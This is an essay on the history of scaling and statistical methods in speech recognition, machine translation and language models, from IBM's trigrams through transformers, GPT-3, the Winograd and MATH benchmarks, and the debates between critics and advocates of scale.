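where P(W|A) is the probability of the words given the sounds. P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the recognizer can ignore it and choose the W that makes P(A|W)P(W) largest. The first factor, the acoustic model, gives the probability that these words would produce these sounds. The second, the language model, gives the probability that anyone would say these words at all.

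Jelinek's group assumed at first that the language model should involve grammar. Stan Petrick, a linguist working with them, said he would "just make a little grammar", but never did. John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, suggested a cruder approach, in which the probability of a word depends only on the two words before it. The group could then estimate that probability by counting three-word sequences, or trigrams. If a pair of words occurs 200 times in the training text and a particular third word follows it 10 times, the estimate is 10/200, or 5 percent.

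The difficulty was a shortage of text. IBM's first system for natural speech had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which allows 125 billion different trigrams. In their joint talk *Twenty Years of Bitext*, Brown and Mercer (2013), two members of the IBM group, recall paying typists to copy out children's books and later acquiring about 100 million words of legal depositions from an antitrust case against IBM. Even that collection could contain less than a thousandth of the possible trigrams. Many of the missing ones were good English, and a recognizer that relied on raw counts would give them a probability of zero and always get them wrong.

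IBM's remedy was smoothing, which mixes the trigram estimate with estimates from pairs and single words:

P(third word) = λ₃ × (trigram estimate) + λ₂ × (pair estimate) + λ₁ × (single-word estimate)

The three weights add up to 1. Suppose someone ends a sentence with "forward the mail" and the recognizer must choose between "mail" and "nail". Here are invented counts from a million words of training text.

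| | "mail" | "nail" |
|---|---|---|
| After "forward the" (40 occurrences) | 0 | 0 |
| After "the" (50,000 occurrences) | 100 | 5 |
| Anywhere (1,000,000 words) | 300 | 20 |

Both candidates score zero on trigrams alone. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, "mail" gets 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.0003 = 0.00063, and "nail" gets 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.00002 = 0.000032. The language model favors "mail" by about 20 to 1. If the speaker mumbles and the acoustic model favors "nail" by 3 to 1, the combined score still favors "mail" by more than 6 to 1.

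This is brute force only in the loose sense. A ten-word sentence from a 5,000-word vocabulary has about 10^37 possible versions, far too many to try. IBM instead used dynamic programming, in which the program keeps the best way of reaching each point in the sentence and discards the others. The linguist Mark Liberman (2010), in *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics*, recalls that Jelinek's favorite word for models based on counting trigrams was "moronic", which Liberman took as a challenge to do better.

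IBM had taken up speech recognition partly because it would use a lot of computing. According to Jelinek, the company feared that computers would soon be powerful enough for every purpose and that its business would dry up. Someone suggested that speech recognition would require "lots of computing cycles", and a task force set up in 1971 recommended starting a research group.

### The ARPA speech project

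In the same year, ARPA (now DARPA) began a five-year project on understanding speech. The goal was a system that would handle connected speech from many speakers with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences, and use no more than a set amount of computing. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the programs his group at Carnegie Mellon University built for the project.

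The first, Hearsay-I, combined separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning. It got 69 percent of sentences wrong on average across a range of tasks. Dragon, which the graduate student James Baker demonstrated in 1974, put all this knowledge into one network and assigned a probability to each step from one state to the next. Such a network is a hidden Markov model, called hidden because the recognizer observes only the sounds and has to infer the states that produced them. Dragon searched every path through its network. Its error rate was 51 percent, but it ran 5 to 10 times slower than Hearsay-I.

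Another student, Bruce Lowerre, then studied which design choices mattered in the two programs. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes the resulting program, which kept Dragon's network but dropped the transition probabilities. Harpy also replaced the full search with beam search, which follows only the paths that score close to the best one. In 1976 it met the project's goals. On a document-retrieval task with 1,011 words, it misunderstood 5 percent of sentences and ran about ten times faster than ARPA had required.

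Jelinek nonetheless calls Dragon "clearly the best" of the project's recognizers and ranks Harpy as the best of those built on templates and hand-written rules. He was hardly neutral, since his own group used hidden Markov models and later hired Baker. He also suggests that the test was easy. By his figures, a recognizer chose among the equivalent of about two equally likely words at each point, compared with seven in IBM's first task. But he remembers the test sentences as questions about warships, which doesn't match Reddy's account, so his figure may not apply to the task on which Harpy succeeded. Harpy was still the better recognizer by ARPA's standards, though Dragon may have contained the better idea.

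Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" uses the ARPA project as an example of statistical methods that did much more computation defeating methods that relied on human knowledge, but Harpy doesn't fit this description. It beat a more statistical program while doing less computation, and it relied on knowledge of grammar and pronunciation that people had supplied. Reddy presents the project as one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate.

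Sutton is right about the decades that followed. Huang, Baker and Reddy write in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014) that statistical learning, supported by computing power and huge amounts of training data, did more than anything else to advance the field. They also say Harpy was based on hidden Markov models, which is hard to reconcile with Reddy's earlier report that Harpy did not use one.

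Linguists had doubted the approach because they knew that no simple network of states could generate a natural language. Huang and colleagues reply that a hidden Markov model is only an approximation, not an account of what language is. If something earlier in a sentence affects what comes later, the designer can add states that record it. Their answer is fair as engineering, but they also concede the linguists' point that the model does not explain language.

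### "The crude force of computers"

IBM's group began working on translation in 1987, using the same formula as for speech recognition. To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E that makes P(F|E)P(E) largest. The formula treats the French as a garbled version of what the speaker thought in English. The researchers again built the language model P(E) by counting word sequences. They estimated P(F|E) from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, known as Hansard, which exist in both languages.

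The program first matched English and French sentences by length and then learned which words corresponded. Mitchell's history of these disputes, *Whether Something Works*, gives IBM's example of the word "starred" in "starred questions". At the start, the program treats every French word as an equally likely translation. But "marquées" and "astérisque" recur in the translations of sentences containing "starred", while the other words vary. The program raises the probabilities of the recurring words, uses them to improve its guesses about which words match in each sentence, and counts again. After many rounds, it connects "starred" with the French for "marked with an asterisk".

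The group submitted its first results to COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics. In a review dated March 1, 1988, an anonymous referee called the statistical approach "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950" and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek describes this as a rejection, but the conference accepted the paper. Way confirms the acceptance in *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation* from the copy that Peter Brown keeps on his office wall. In the 2013 talk, Brown pointed out that computers around 1950 could store between 20 and 2,000 ten-digit numbers, and suggested that the referee should have written "the force of crude computers is not science". The serious argument in his joke is that nobody could have tested the idea properly in 1950.

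Way collected memories of a talk Brown gave at another conference that year, where listeners shook their heads and grunted in disbelief. Some laughed the method off as a return to word-by-word translation, a criticism that one of Way's informants thinks "was probably a fair comment at the time".

The paper was modest, and in it the IBM researchers asked others to cooperate and hoped to add grammar later. They had the same hope for speech recognition, where Jelinek says they were "sure" that a suitable grammatical approach would beat counting trigrams. In 1987 they commissioned a large collection of sentences with the grammatical structure marked by hand, so that a program could learn from it. They also tried giving their language model the parts of speech of the preceding words, but this didn't help. Decision trees, which pick out the most informative features of the preceding text, helped,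 but not enough to justify the added complexity.

Their translation program, Candide, eventually included linguistic knowledge. After a two-week French course, Robert Mercer entered the forms of 12,000 French verbs. The group then added rules for rearranging questions and complex verbs, as well as bilingual dictionaries and lists of names. Brown said in 2013 that they had never opposed linguistics but "just didn't know any".

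### The Montreal debate

Mercer took a harder line in June 1992, when a conference in Montreal chose "Empiricist versus Rationalist Methods" as its theme. The empiricists learned from translated text, while the rationalists wrote rules. *Statistical Methods Gaining Ground* (Whitecomb, 1992) reports Mercer's prediction that rationalist methods would be "on the scrapheap five years from now". Mercer argued that speech recognition had improved dramatically once statistics replaced phonetic rules. He expected the same in translation, because everyone now had the computing power that only IBM had in the 1970s. He also quoted Jelinek's remark that performance went up every time he fired a linguist. When Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon replied that speech recognition could hardly be called a success, Mercer answered that it was an incredible success compared with the rationalist version.

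Yorick Wilks, a British specialist in language processing, sided with the rationalists. He compared Candide to stone soup, after the folk tale of a traveler who claims to make soup from a stone and then borrows all the real ingredients. Wilks (1993), in *Corpora and Machine Translation*, claims that the purely statistical version could translate only about 40 percent of sentences acceptably, and that IBM then added whatever linguistic knowledge would raise the figure. He cites unpublished tests, supervised by DARPA, of Candide and Systran, a commercial system that represented the rationalist side. Candide did well but "significantly worse" than Systran on texts that neither had trained on, and its quality varied more. Wilks also wrote that IBM had done better than many skeptics had thought possible, and that Systran had been at about the same level after a similar number of years.

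The conference ended with a mock medieval debate in which participants argued for methods they didn't use themselves. Mitchell, who listened to a recording, quotes Geoffrey Sampson's complaint that the empiricists were "just throwing the Canadian Hansard at" their computers and hoping they would find the patterns. Sampson was playing a part, since he had helped direct the collection of hand-marked sentences that led Jelinek's group to commission its own. Kenneth Church, who built statistical systems at AT&T, told the audience that statistics offered a free lunch, but "that doesn't make the lunch any good". Supporters of the statistical method evidently knew the case against it well. Most of the active participants expected hybrids of statistics and linguistic knowledge to prevail.

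### Google and the switch to neural networks

Scale also improved machine translation, as Franz Och of Google showed in a talk at a research workshop in 2005. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes the talk from the memory of one co-author who was there. Och showed a chart of translation quality against the amount of text used to train the language model. Quality rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the text, up to a system that had used well over a trillion words and more than a thousand processor cores. The audience was visibly shaken, because the chart seemed to make years of research irrelevant. A model that Google published in 2007 was trained on 2 trillion words, about 20,000 times as many as IBM had in its legal depositions.

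Google's system looked up short phrases in a table learned from translated text and used an n-gram model, which counts sequences of *n* words, to choose the most natural English. Other researchers tried for years to add grammar or meaning to such systems. Philip Resnik, who led the discussion after Brown and Mercer's talk, called it "awfully depressing" to spend a year on an interesting idea and then get a bigger improvement by doubling the training data. Around 2009, Way thought researchers were finally demonstrating the value of syntax. But Saphra and colleagues find that this work produced "no lasting inventions", and that Google's statistical system was still a table of phrases when it was retired.

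Google's advantage lasted about eight years. In 2013 an academic group using modest hardware clearly won the annual competition for translation into English, because its program stored n-gram models much more efficiently. By then, researchers were turning to neural networks in which one part of the program encodes the whole source sentence as numbers and another produces the translation word by word. This design dated from 1997, but it became practical only when researchers could train such networks on graphics chips. Google Translate switched to it in 2016, and research on the older statistical systems quickly faded.

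Saphra and colleagues call the years after 2005 the first era of large language models and compare them with the period since ChatGPT appeared. In both periods, a company with far more data and computing power overtook academic research, and many researchers wondered what was left for them to do. They suggest that such gaps eventually close and that a new method can suddenly replace one that seemed unbeatable.

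The comparison fits the shock of 2005 and the steady gain from each doubling, but it gives less reason to expect universities to catch up again. Each improvement in n-gram models required twice the data and therefore roughly twice the hardware, so companies looked for gains elsewhere while cheaper computers helped everyone else catch up. More recently, as the paper acknowledges, the computing used for leading models has grown much faster than hardware has become cheaper. Google's old model was also only one component of a translation program, whereas today's language models are products that handle many tasks.

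### Which objections survived

The plateau claim was mostly wrong here, and Wilks made an unusually specific version of it. He thought extending IBM's model from three-word to four-word sequences would require a prohibitive amount of computing, which would severely limit the model's quality. Google later used five-word sequences. Wilks also thought no serious statistical method could translate "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall" into a language where "several" must take the gender of those who fell. He admitted that, with enough text, some statistic would cover any such case, but he doubted this would ever be practical. His argument therefore depended on the cost of data and computing, which fell enormously.

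He was right that short sequences would never be enough. Brown and Mercer were also right to doubt, even in 2013, that "a brute force 20-gram language model" would work well. With a 5,000-word vocabulary there are about 10^74 possible sequences of twenty words, and no amount of text would make counting them useful. Programs learned to use longer contexts through neural networks, a new method that also required more computing.

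Mercer's forecast was too optimistic as well. A year before his deadline, Wilks, Church and colleagues (1996) reported in *Statistical versus knowledge-based machine translation* that translation programs were in daily use at a federal office in Ohio and at the European Commission, and that Japanese customers had bought more than 6,000. Few of these can have been statistical, since that method was barely used outside the laboratory. Rule-based programs also did well in narrow fields, such as Canada's MÉTÉO, which translated weather reports without human help. Rule-based systems therefore still did much of the practical work through the mid-1990s, but the statistical approach was already prominent among researchers by 1998 and dominant soon afterward.

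Hybrids lasted longer in speech recognition than in translation. From about 2010, developers kept their hidden Markov models and added neural networks to them, and this combination was still the state of the art in 2014. But both methods in it learn from data. The hybrid of statistics and grammar that the Montreal participants had expected never became dominant.

The generality claim also did badly. The same formula worked for both speech and translation, and for pairs of languages less alike than English and French, such as Arabic and English in Google's first public system. In 1993 Wilks wrote that nobody could really imagine summarizing text or answering questions by purely statistical methods. Language models built on the transformer, a network design that came out of translation research in 2017, now do both. His concern about data was better founded. IBM depended on the Canadian parliament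 for its training text, and few languages have anything comparable. Saphra and colleagues note that machine translation is still impossible for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

Brown recalls that the early system took ten minutes to translate a ten-word sentence, and Wilks put it at an hour. That was far too slow for practical use, but faster computers solved the problem. The method saved labor because nobody had to write rules for each new pair of languages. Mitchell notes that success depended partly on readers who would accept rough translations. In a 1993 article on good uses for "crummy" machine translation, Church and Eduard Hovy observed that end users were easier to persuade than professional translators. For someone who only needs the gist of an email, even a poor translation may be worth having if it costs almost nothing.

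The insight claim is the hardest to settle. Wilks complained that IBM could not explain why its program got some sentences right and others wrong, and he compared this to the work of a witch doctor. Yet he admitted that IBM's results frightened people like him, because the rules and structures they cared about might turn out to be "just fluff". If so, researchers had learned something important from the crude force of computers, though mostly about how much a program could do without their theories. Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig later argued over whether such models can explain anything about language.

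## Language models from the transformer to ChatGPT

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in the summer of 2017. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, heard one of its designers, Jakob Uszkoreit, present it at a workshop in New York. She remembers him "almost trolling" an audience of language researchers by stressing how well the design worked even though it used so little knowledge of language. She says most people concluded, "This is all just hacks." Thomas McCoy, now a linguist at Yale, recalls that his research team dismissed transformers that summer as "clearly just a flash in the pan".

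Both were speaking to Quanta Magazine, which interviewed 19 current and former language researchers for an oral history it published in April 2025. By then the researchers knew how things had turned out, and those who remember being surprised or seeing it coming may exaggerate how sure they had been. The interviews are good evidence of what researchers disliked about scaling, but papers and emails from the time are more reliable evidence of what they predicted.

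### Predicting the next word

Like the language model in IBM's speech recognizer, a transformer can assign a probability to every word that might come next, or more precisely to every token, which is a word or piece of a word. IBM's model based its probabilities on the previous two words, while the transformers that OpenAI studied in 2020 typically used up to 1,024 previous tokens.

A transformer draws on earlier text through a step called attention. For each token, the network compares a list of numbers representing it with lists representing the earlier tokens. It turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average information from those tokens. It repeats this in many layers, and learns from examples which tokens should get the most weight. Earlier networks had to read a text one word after another, but a transformer in training can process every position in a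 passage at once. This parallel processing suits graphics chips and lets researchers use far more computing.

A language model is trained to predict the next word in a text. Suppose the network is given "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too" and assigns a 20 percent probability to "large", the word that actually follows. Its loss, or error, on that word is −ln 0.2, about 1.6. At 50 percent, the loss would have been about 0.7. Training adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to lower the average loss. Nobody has to label the text, so developers can use as much of it as they can collect and process.

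In October 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, using the text on both sides of the gap. Researchers fine-tuned it by training it further on examples of a particular task, and it broke records on many language tests. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, checked the results people submitted to a public leaderboard. He told Quanta Magazine that more and more of them were "old or simple ideas scaled up". He recalls that people usually assumed transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, remembers thinking that this "scaling game" was not inherently interesting.

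### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In this period, language models defeated the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that was supposed to be out of reach for text statistics. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed it in 2010. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped create the test.

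A typical question gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and asks what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so any rule that ignores this word, such as choosing the nearest noun, gets one version right and the other wrong. The test presents one of the two versions at random, so such a rule scores 50 percent on average, while people score about 95 percent.

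The rules also excluded sentences that a program could solve by noticing which words often occur together. A sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast" would not qualify, because "fast" often appears near "racecar". The test's creators thought that without these shortcuts, a program would need common sense, such as knowing how objects fit into containers.

At the only competition, in 2016, six programs tried 60 related pronoun problems, and the best got 58 percent right. Most of the others relied on built-in knowledge that included only the facts needed for the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5 percent on the original sentences with a pretrained language model. By November another group had reached 90.1 percent with RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT.

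A language model can take such a test by putting each noun in place of the pronoun and checking which sentence it assigns the higher probability. But RoBERTa's success is hard to interpret as evidence about brute force. A table in Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) gives it about as many parameters as BERT, 355 million against 340 million, but ten times as much training text. The group that used it had also fine-tuned it on a large collection of similar sentences written by crowd workers, though Levesque's colleagues had never intended anyone to train for the test. The extra text and the fine-tuning both helped, and the final score doesn't show how much each contributed.

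Douglas Hofstadter's prediction about chess had failed, but his prediction about this challenge was more accurate. In a February 2011 email to Davis, he warned that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was correct. He was right that a program would pass the test and that people would still doubt its understanding. But he expected engineers to find tricks for one narrow kind of problem, and the entrants who had prepared most narrowly failed. The method that worked was general and also performed well on many other language tasks.

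The test had a flaw, but one too small to explain RoBERTa's result. A group led by Trichelair found in 2018 that word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences most researchers used. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program could choose the roof just because people repair roofs more often than trees. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57 percent, roughly what *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports for the first program to beat chance, in 2018. To reach 90.1 percent, RoBERTa must have got at least 88 percent of the other sentences right.

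Elazar and colleagues raised more serious objections in 2021. They blamed lenient scoring, clues left in the sentences, and training text so large that it might give away the answers. The original sentences had been on the web for years. When they corrected for these problems, the models' performance dropped significantly.

At a symposium in 2015, someone had already asked Morgenstern what to conclude if a statistical program passed, and she replied that the challenge would not be "the test we thought it was". No program had come close at the time, so she was not excusing a defeat. Her answer still leaves the test some use, because a program that fails it lacks something people have, but passing it no longer counts as proof of common sense. Either these sentences require less common sense than their writers believed, or ordinary text contains more of it than they expected a program to find,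 and the 90.1 percent result does not show which.

### Eleven percent for ten times the compute

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described how quickly loss falls as transformers grow. They worked mostly at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. They trained models with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When they divided the compute in the best way between a larger model and more text, the loss *L* closely followed the formula

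*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050

where *C* is the compute in petaflop/s-days and *C*₀ is a constant, about 310 million. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 percent. The table gives the formula's values. The last column converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would be just as hard to choose among, the same kind of measure Jelinek used to compare speech tasks.

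| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.98 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 5.4 |

The trend held over eight orders of magnitude with no sign of bending, so a company could estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. The details of the design hardly mattered. Among networks of the same size, the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of up to 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent.

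The same formula also supports the opposite conclusion. Each row of the table takes ten times as much compute as the one above it and brings a smaller improvement. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote of "diminishing returns", and the philosopher Toby Ord has since argued that returns of this kind are very poor.

Both sides have the arithmetic right but disagree about how much a given fall in loss matters, which the formula does not measure. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word. Kaplan's group estimated this minimum at 1.7, though the figure is very uncertain. If it is about right, going from 10 to 100 petaflop/s-days cuts the total loss by 11 percent but the avoidable part by nearly 40 percent. The group also warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide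 sudden changes in what a model can do, just as steady economic growth can hide the particular inventions behind it.

Scale alone was not enough. LSTMs, an older type of network, did as well as transformers on the first words of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Bender and colleagues note that adding parameters had brought LSTMs no noticeable gains. Researchers needed the transformer before more compute could help this much, even if the people who called it a collection of hacks were right.

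Kaplan and colleagues predicted that their formula would fail at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, where it conflicted with their separate formula for data. Beyond that point, a model trained by their recipe would be too large for the amount of text it received. They suggested that transformers might reach their best possible performance there, which was an unusually specific forecast of a plateau from people who favored larger models. They also admitted that they had no solid theory of why any of their formulas held. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla project showed that the recipe was wrong because it gave large models too little text.

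### GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. Like its predecessor, GPT-2, it was a transformer trained to predict the next token. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and learned from 570 gigabytes of text, about 35 times as much as BERT.

Users could give GPT-3 a task without fine-tuning it. They described the task in a few lines, perhaps with some examples, and GPT-3 continued the pattern. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that he set out to show his colleagues it was a "party trick". He thought it had only memorized things and would fail the logic questions he planned to give it. After several attempts he had to report that it was "definitely much more than a party trick". Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the problems his recent doctoral students had worked on, and thought he could reproduce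 five years of a student's work in a month.

OpenAI asked people to tell news articles written by GPT-3 from real ones, and they were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The test was weak because the readers could not ask questions and news articles follow familiar patterns. GPT-3 also made many mistakes. Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in AI, remembers that about two-thirds of the commonsense knowledge she got from GPT-3 was good, compared with almost none from GPT-2. When Nazneen Rajani, another researcher, asked GPT-3 whether women should be allowed to vote, the answer was no.

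These results seriously weakened the generality claim. Skeptics of statistical methods had expected each language task to need its own analysis, but a single program, GPT-3, attempted nearly all of them without special training. The belief that transformers would need a new breakthrough to get far beyond BERT also looked wrong, because GPT-3 was mostly an existing method on a much larger scale.

### The octopus argument

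The same year, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, made the best-known argument that no amount of text would be enough, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish form, the words on the page, from meaning, which connects words to what a speaker wants to convey about something outside language. A language model trained on text receives only form, so they conclude that it has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

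They illustrate this with a story about two people on separate islands who exchange text messages through an undersea cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable, listens for a long time, then cuts one person off and answers in their place. Its replies may be convincing in ordinary conversation. But then a bear attacks the person on the other island, who grabs some sticks and asks for advice. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot help, because it has never encountered a bear, a stick or anything else the words refer to.

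Julian Michael, the student who had found the scaling game uninteresting, replied in a long blog post, *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020). He separates the claim about meaning from the claim that a text-only system would eventually reveal its lack of understanding. The second claim is only that there is some test the system would fail, so passing any particular test cannot refute it.

Bender and Koller did make one prediction that other people could check. They gave GPT-2 simple arithmetic problems, which it got wrong, and wrote that such problems were beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system that learns only to predict text. The prediction failed almost as soon as they made it, when the writer Gwern Branwen gave several of their prompts to GPT-3 and it answered the arithmetic correctly. With some coaxing, GPT-3 also produced reasonable advice about the bear, but that case was less clear.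 Michael points out that GPT-3 had almost certainly seen official advice on bears, and that a helpful person would not need coaxing.

His own first objection is that language models learn to predict what people are likely to write, which often differs from what is true. People mention that a sheep is black because that is unusual, but they rarely mention that one is white. When a researcher asked BERT to complete "A robin is not a", its top prediction was "robin". That may mean BERT had learned nothing about robins, or that nobody had trained it to give true answers.

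He then argues that a learner can work out most of what words mean from text. Suppose the octopus has learned from conversations how every color word ranks from light to dark, from warm to cool and so on, without knowing what light or warm looks like. If it comes ashore and someone shows it an example of each extreme, it can pick out lavender without ever having been shown anything lavender. Michael thinks it must have learned part of the word's meaning underwater. If so, the octopus needs only a small "toehold" outside language.

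Text may even contain such toeholds. Bender and Koller had said that a model trained on all public Java code, without ever seeing the code run, could not work out what a program would do. But programmers write tests into their code that specify the output expected for a given input. A model predicting the next token in one of these tests has to work out the result of the program. Bender and Koller acknowledged this, but said that a person would have to equip the learner to recognize the tests. Michael replied that the learner might need only a general tendency to look for useful patterns.

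I find Michael's argument persuasive as an answer to the prediction, but it doesn't refute the claim about meaning, and in 2020 he didn't say it did. In his post he grants that if understanding means knowing what people use language for, language models don't have it. A model also has no category for facts separate from common beliefs or things that newspapers report. In 2025 he told Quanta Magazine that between the lines he had been "eviscerating" the paper, though the post itself was kinder than that.

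Chatbots of 2025 and 2026 solve mathematical problems far harder than those that defeated GPT-2, so the arithmetic prediction is no longer defensible. They are a poor test of the claim about text alone, because developers also train them on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running the code they write. This training supplies some of the contact with the world that the octopus lacked. GPT-3 is better evidence, because it learned only from text. Better performance cannot settle what the word "meaning" should cover. Bender had not changed her mind by 2025. She called chatbots "synthetic text-extruding machines" and the field's reliance on them a dead end.

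### "Stochastic Parrots"

Bender's next paper began when Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, asked her whether anyone had written about the possible harms of ever larger language models. Gebru said her colleagues kept pushing to build a bigger model than OpenAI's. Together with others, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose title compares language models to parrots that string words together by probability.

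Bender and colleagues wrote that transformers had "been able to continuously benefit" from more parameters and more data, and they expected models to keep growing for as long as this helped. They asked whether the gains justified the expense and harm, and who would bear them. People often misremember their paper as a prediction that large models would fail.

Their evidence on the resources used to train models is mixed. The compute used for the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years, much faster than computer chips had improved. They also cite an estimate that it cost $150,000 in computing to improve translation quality by a tiny 0.1 points on a standard scale, and another that one training procedure emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 5 tons a year for an average person. Both estimates are for a program that tries out many network designs, so they are a poor guide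 to the expense and emissions of training one model. Training BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across the United States.

The argument about who is harmed is stronger. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, who are threatened by rising seas, to suffer the environmental effects of English language models when nobody builds similar ones for their language, Dhivehi. Cheaper computing does not answer that objection. Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher in India, disliked how the paper split the field into two camps, but she credits that period with making researchers worry about languages outside the top five. After ChatGPT appeared, the first idea in India was to have models work in English and then translate the results. Bali objects that a translated math problem about dividing a key lime pie is little use to a child who has never heard of one.

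The paper also criticized the data. Nobody can read hundreds of gigabytes of text, and text from the web overrepresents young people, rich countries and the views of people who already dominate online discussion. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as developers could document. GPT-3's answer about women voting is one example of the abusive and prejudiced output they reasonably warned about. But a developer who strictly followed the recommendation could hardly have built GPT-3, and the paper does not describe another method that would have matched it.

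### After ChatGPT

Organizers surveyed opinions on scaling at the field's main conference in 2022, where the doctoral student Liam Dugan dismissed the people who thought scaling would lead to general intelligence. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalls that many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day. A week later, someone at a language processing conference asked whether it would be the last one.

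Progress did not plateau between BERT and ChatGPT, though people kept predicting that it would, as Gary Marcus prominently did in 2022. More compute explains only part of this progress. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on people's judgments of good and bad answers, which made it far more useful than a program that only continued web text. That supports Michael's suspicion that earlier models had abilities that nobody had properly drawn out.

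The generality claim fared worst, at least for tasks in English. The best remaining evidence for it comes from languages that large models perform poorly in, which have much less text to learn from.

The critics were right that costs would keep rising and that few institutions could afford them. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria says that anyone can now experiment with a language model, but that studying one closely takes a great deal of computing. Beltagy compares large models to the Large Hadron Collider, an expensive instrument that physicists cannot do without. That is a good defense of the expense if scientists can examine the models. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's source code, and many researchers doubted that paying to query a company's product counted as science. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, gave up on building another test because she thought she would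 be doing "product testing for free". Beltagy and his colleagues built an open model, OLMo, so that researchers would not have to depend on companies.

Her complaint is also a good version of the insight claim, since researchers can learn from a score what a program can do but not why it can do it. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks the transformer is the wrong model of how language works, even though it "could do amazing things" with enough data. But a program that learns grammar from text alone is a remarkable thing to study. McCoy regrets that his colleagues have become "LLM-ologists", experts on large language models instead of language, but he also says that linguists can now test questions they used to argue about as philosophy.

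## Tests that scale was not expected to pass: MATH and ARC-AGI

In March 2021, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a test on which larger language models did barely better than smaller ones. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. One problem is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones; the answer is seven. The best language model got 6.9 percent of the test problems right. The researchers also gave 20 problems to university students, who had an hour to solve them by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 40 percent, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 percent.

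Hendrycks and colleagues expected larger transformers to solve most text-based tests, but they wrote that for strong mathematical reasoning, "simply increasing budgets and model parameter counts will be impractical" if trends continued. They thought the field would probably need new algorithms.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40 percent on MATH. The paper's GPT-2 results give roughly the same figure. The smallest version, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4 percent and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9, so a tenfold increase in size added about 1.3 points. At that rate, reaching 40 percent would take 26 more tenfold increases. The estimate is weak because it extends a trend across 26 orders of magnitude from models that span little more than one.

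Later in 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create the dataset, organized a contest in which professional forecasters predicted future scores. They expected 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022, and a little over 50 percent by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how optimistic the 2025 figure was. Google announced a score of 50.3 percent on June 30, 2022.

### What Minerva added to scale

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google made its program, Minerva, from PaLM, a general language model. The researchers trained PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages whose formulas they had preserved. At test time they showed Minerva four worked examples, and it wrote out its solution step by step.

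They also had Minerva solve each problem many times and submit its most common answer. Suppose 20 of 64 solutions to the marble problem reach the right answer, seven, and no other answer comes up more than 10 times. Minerva then submits seven, even though more than two-thirds of its solutions are wrong. This method works because a problem usually has many wrong answers and only one right one.

The results let a reader separate three of the ingredients.

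| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
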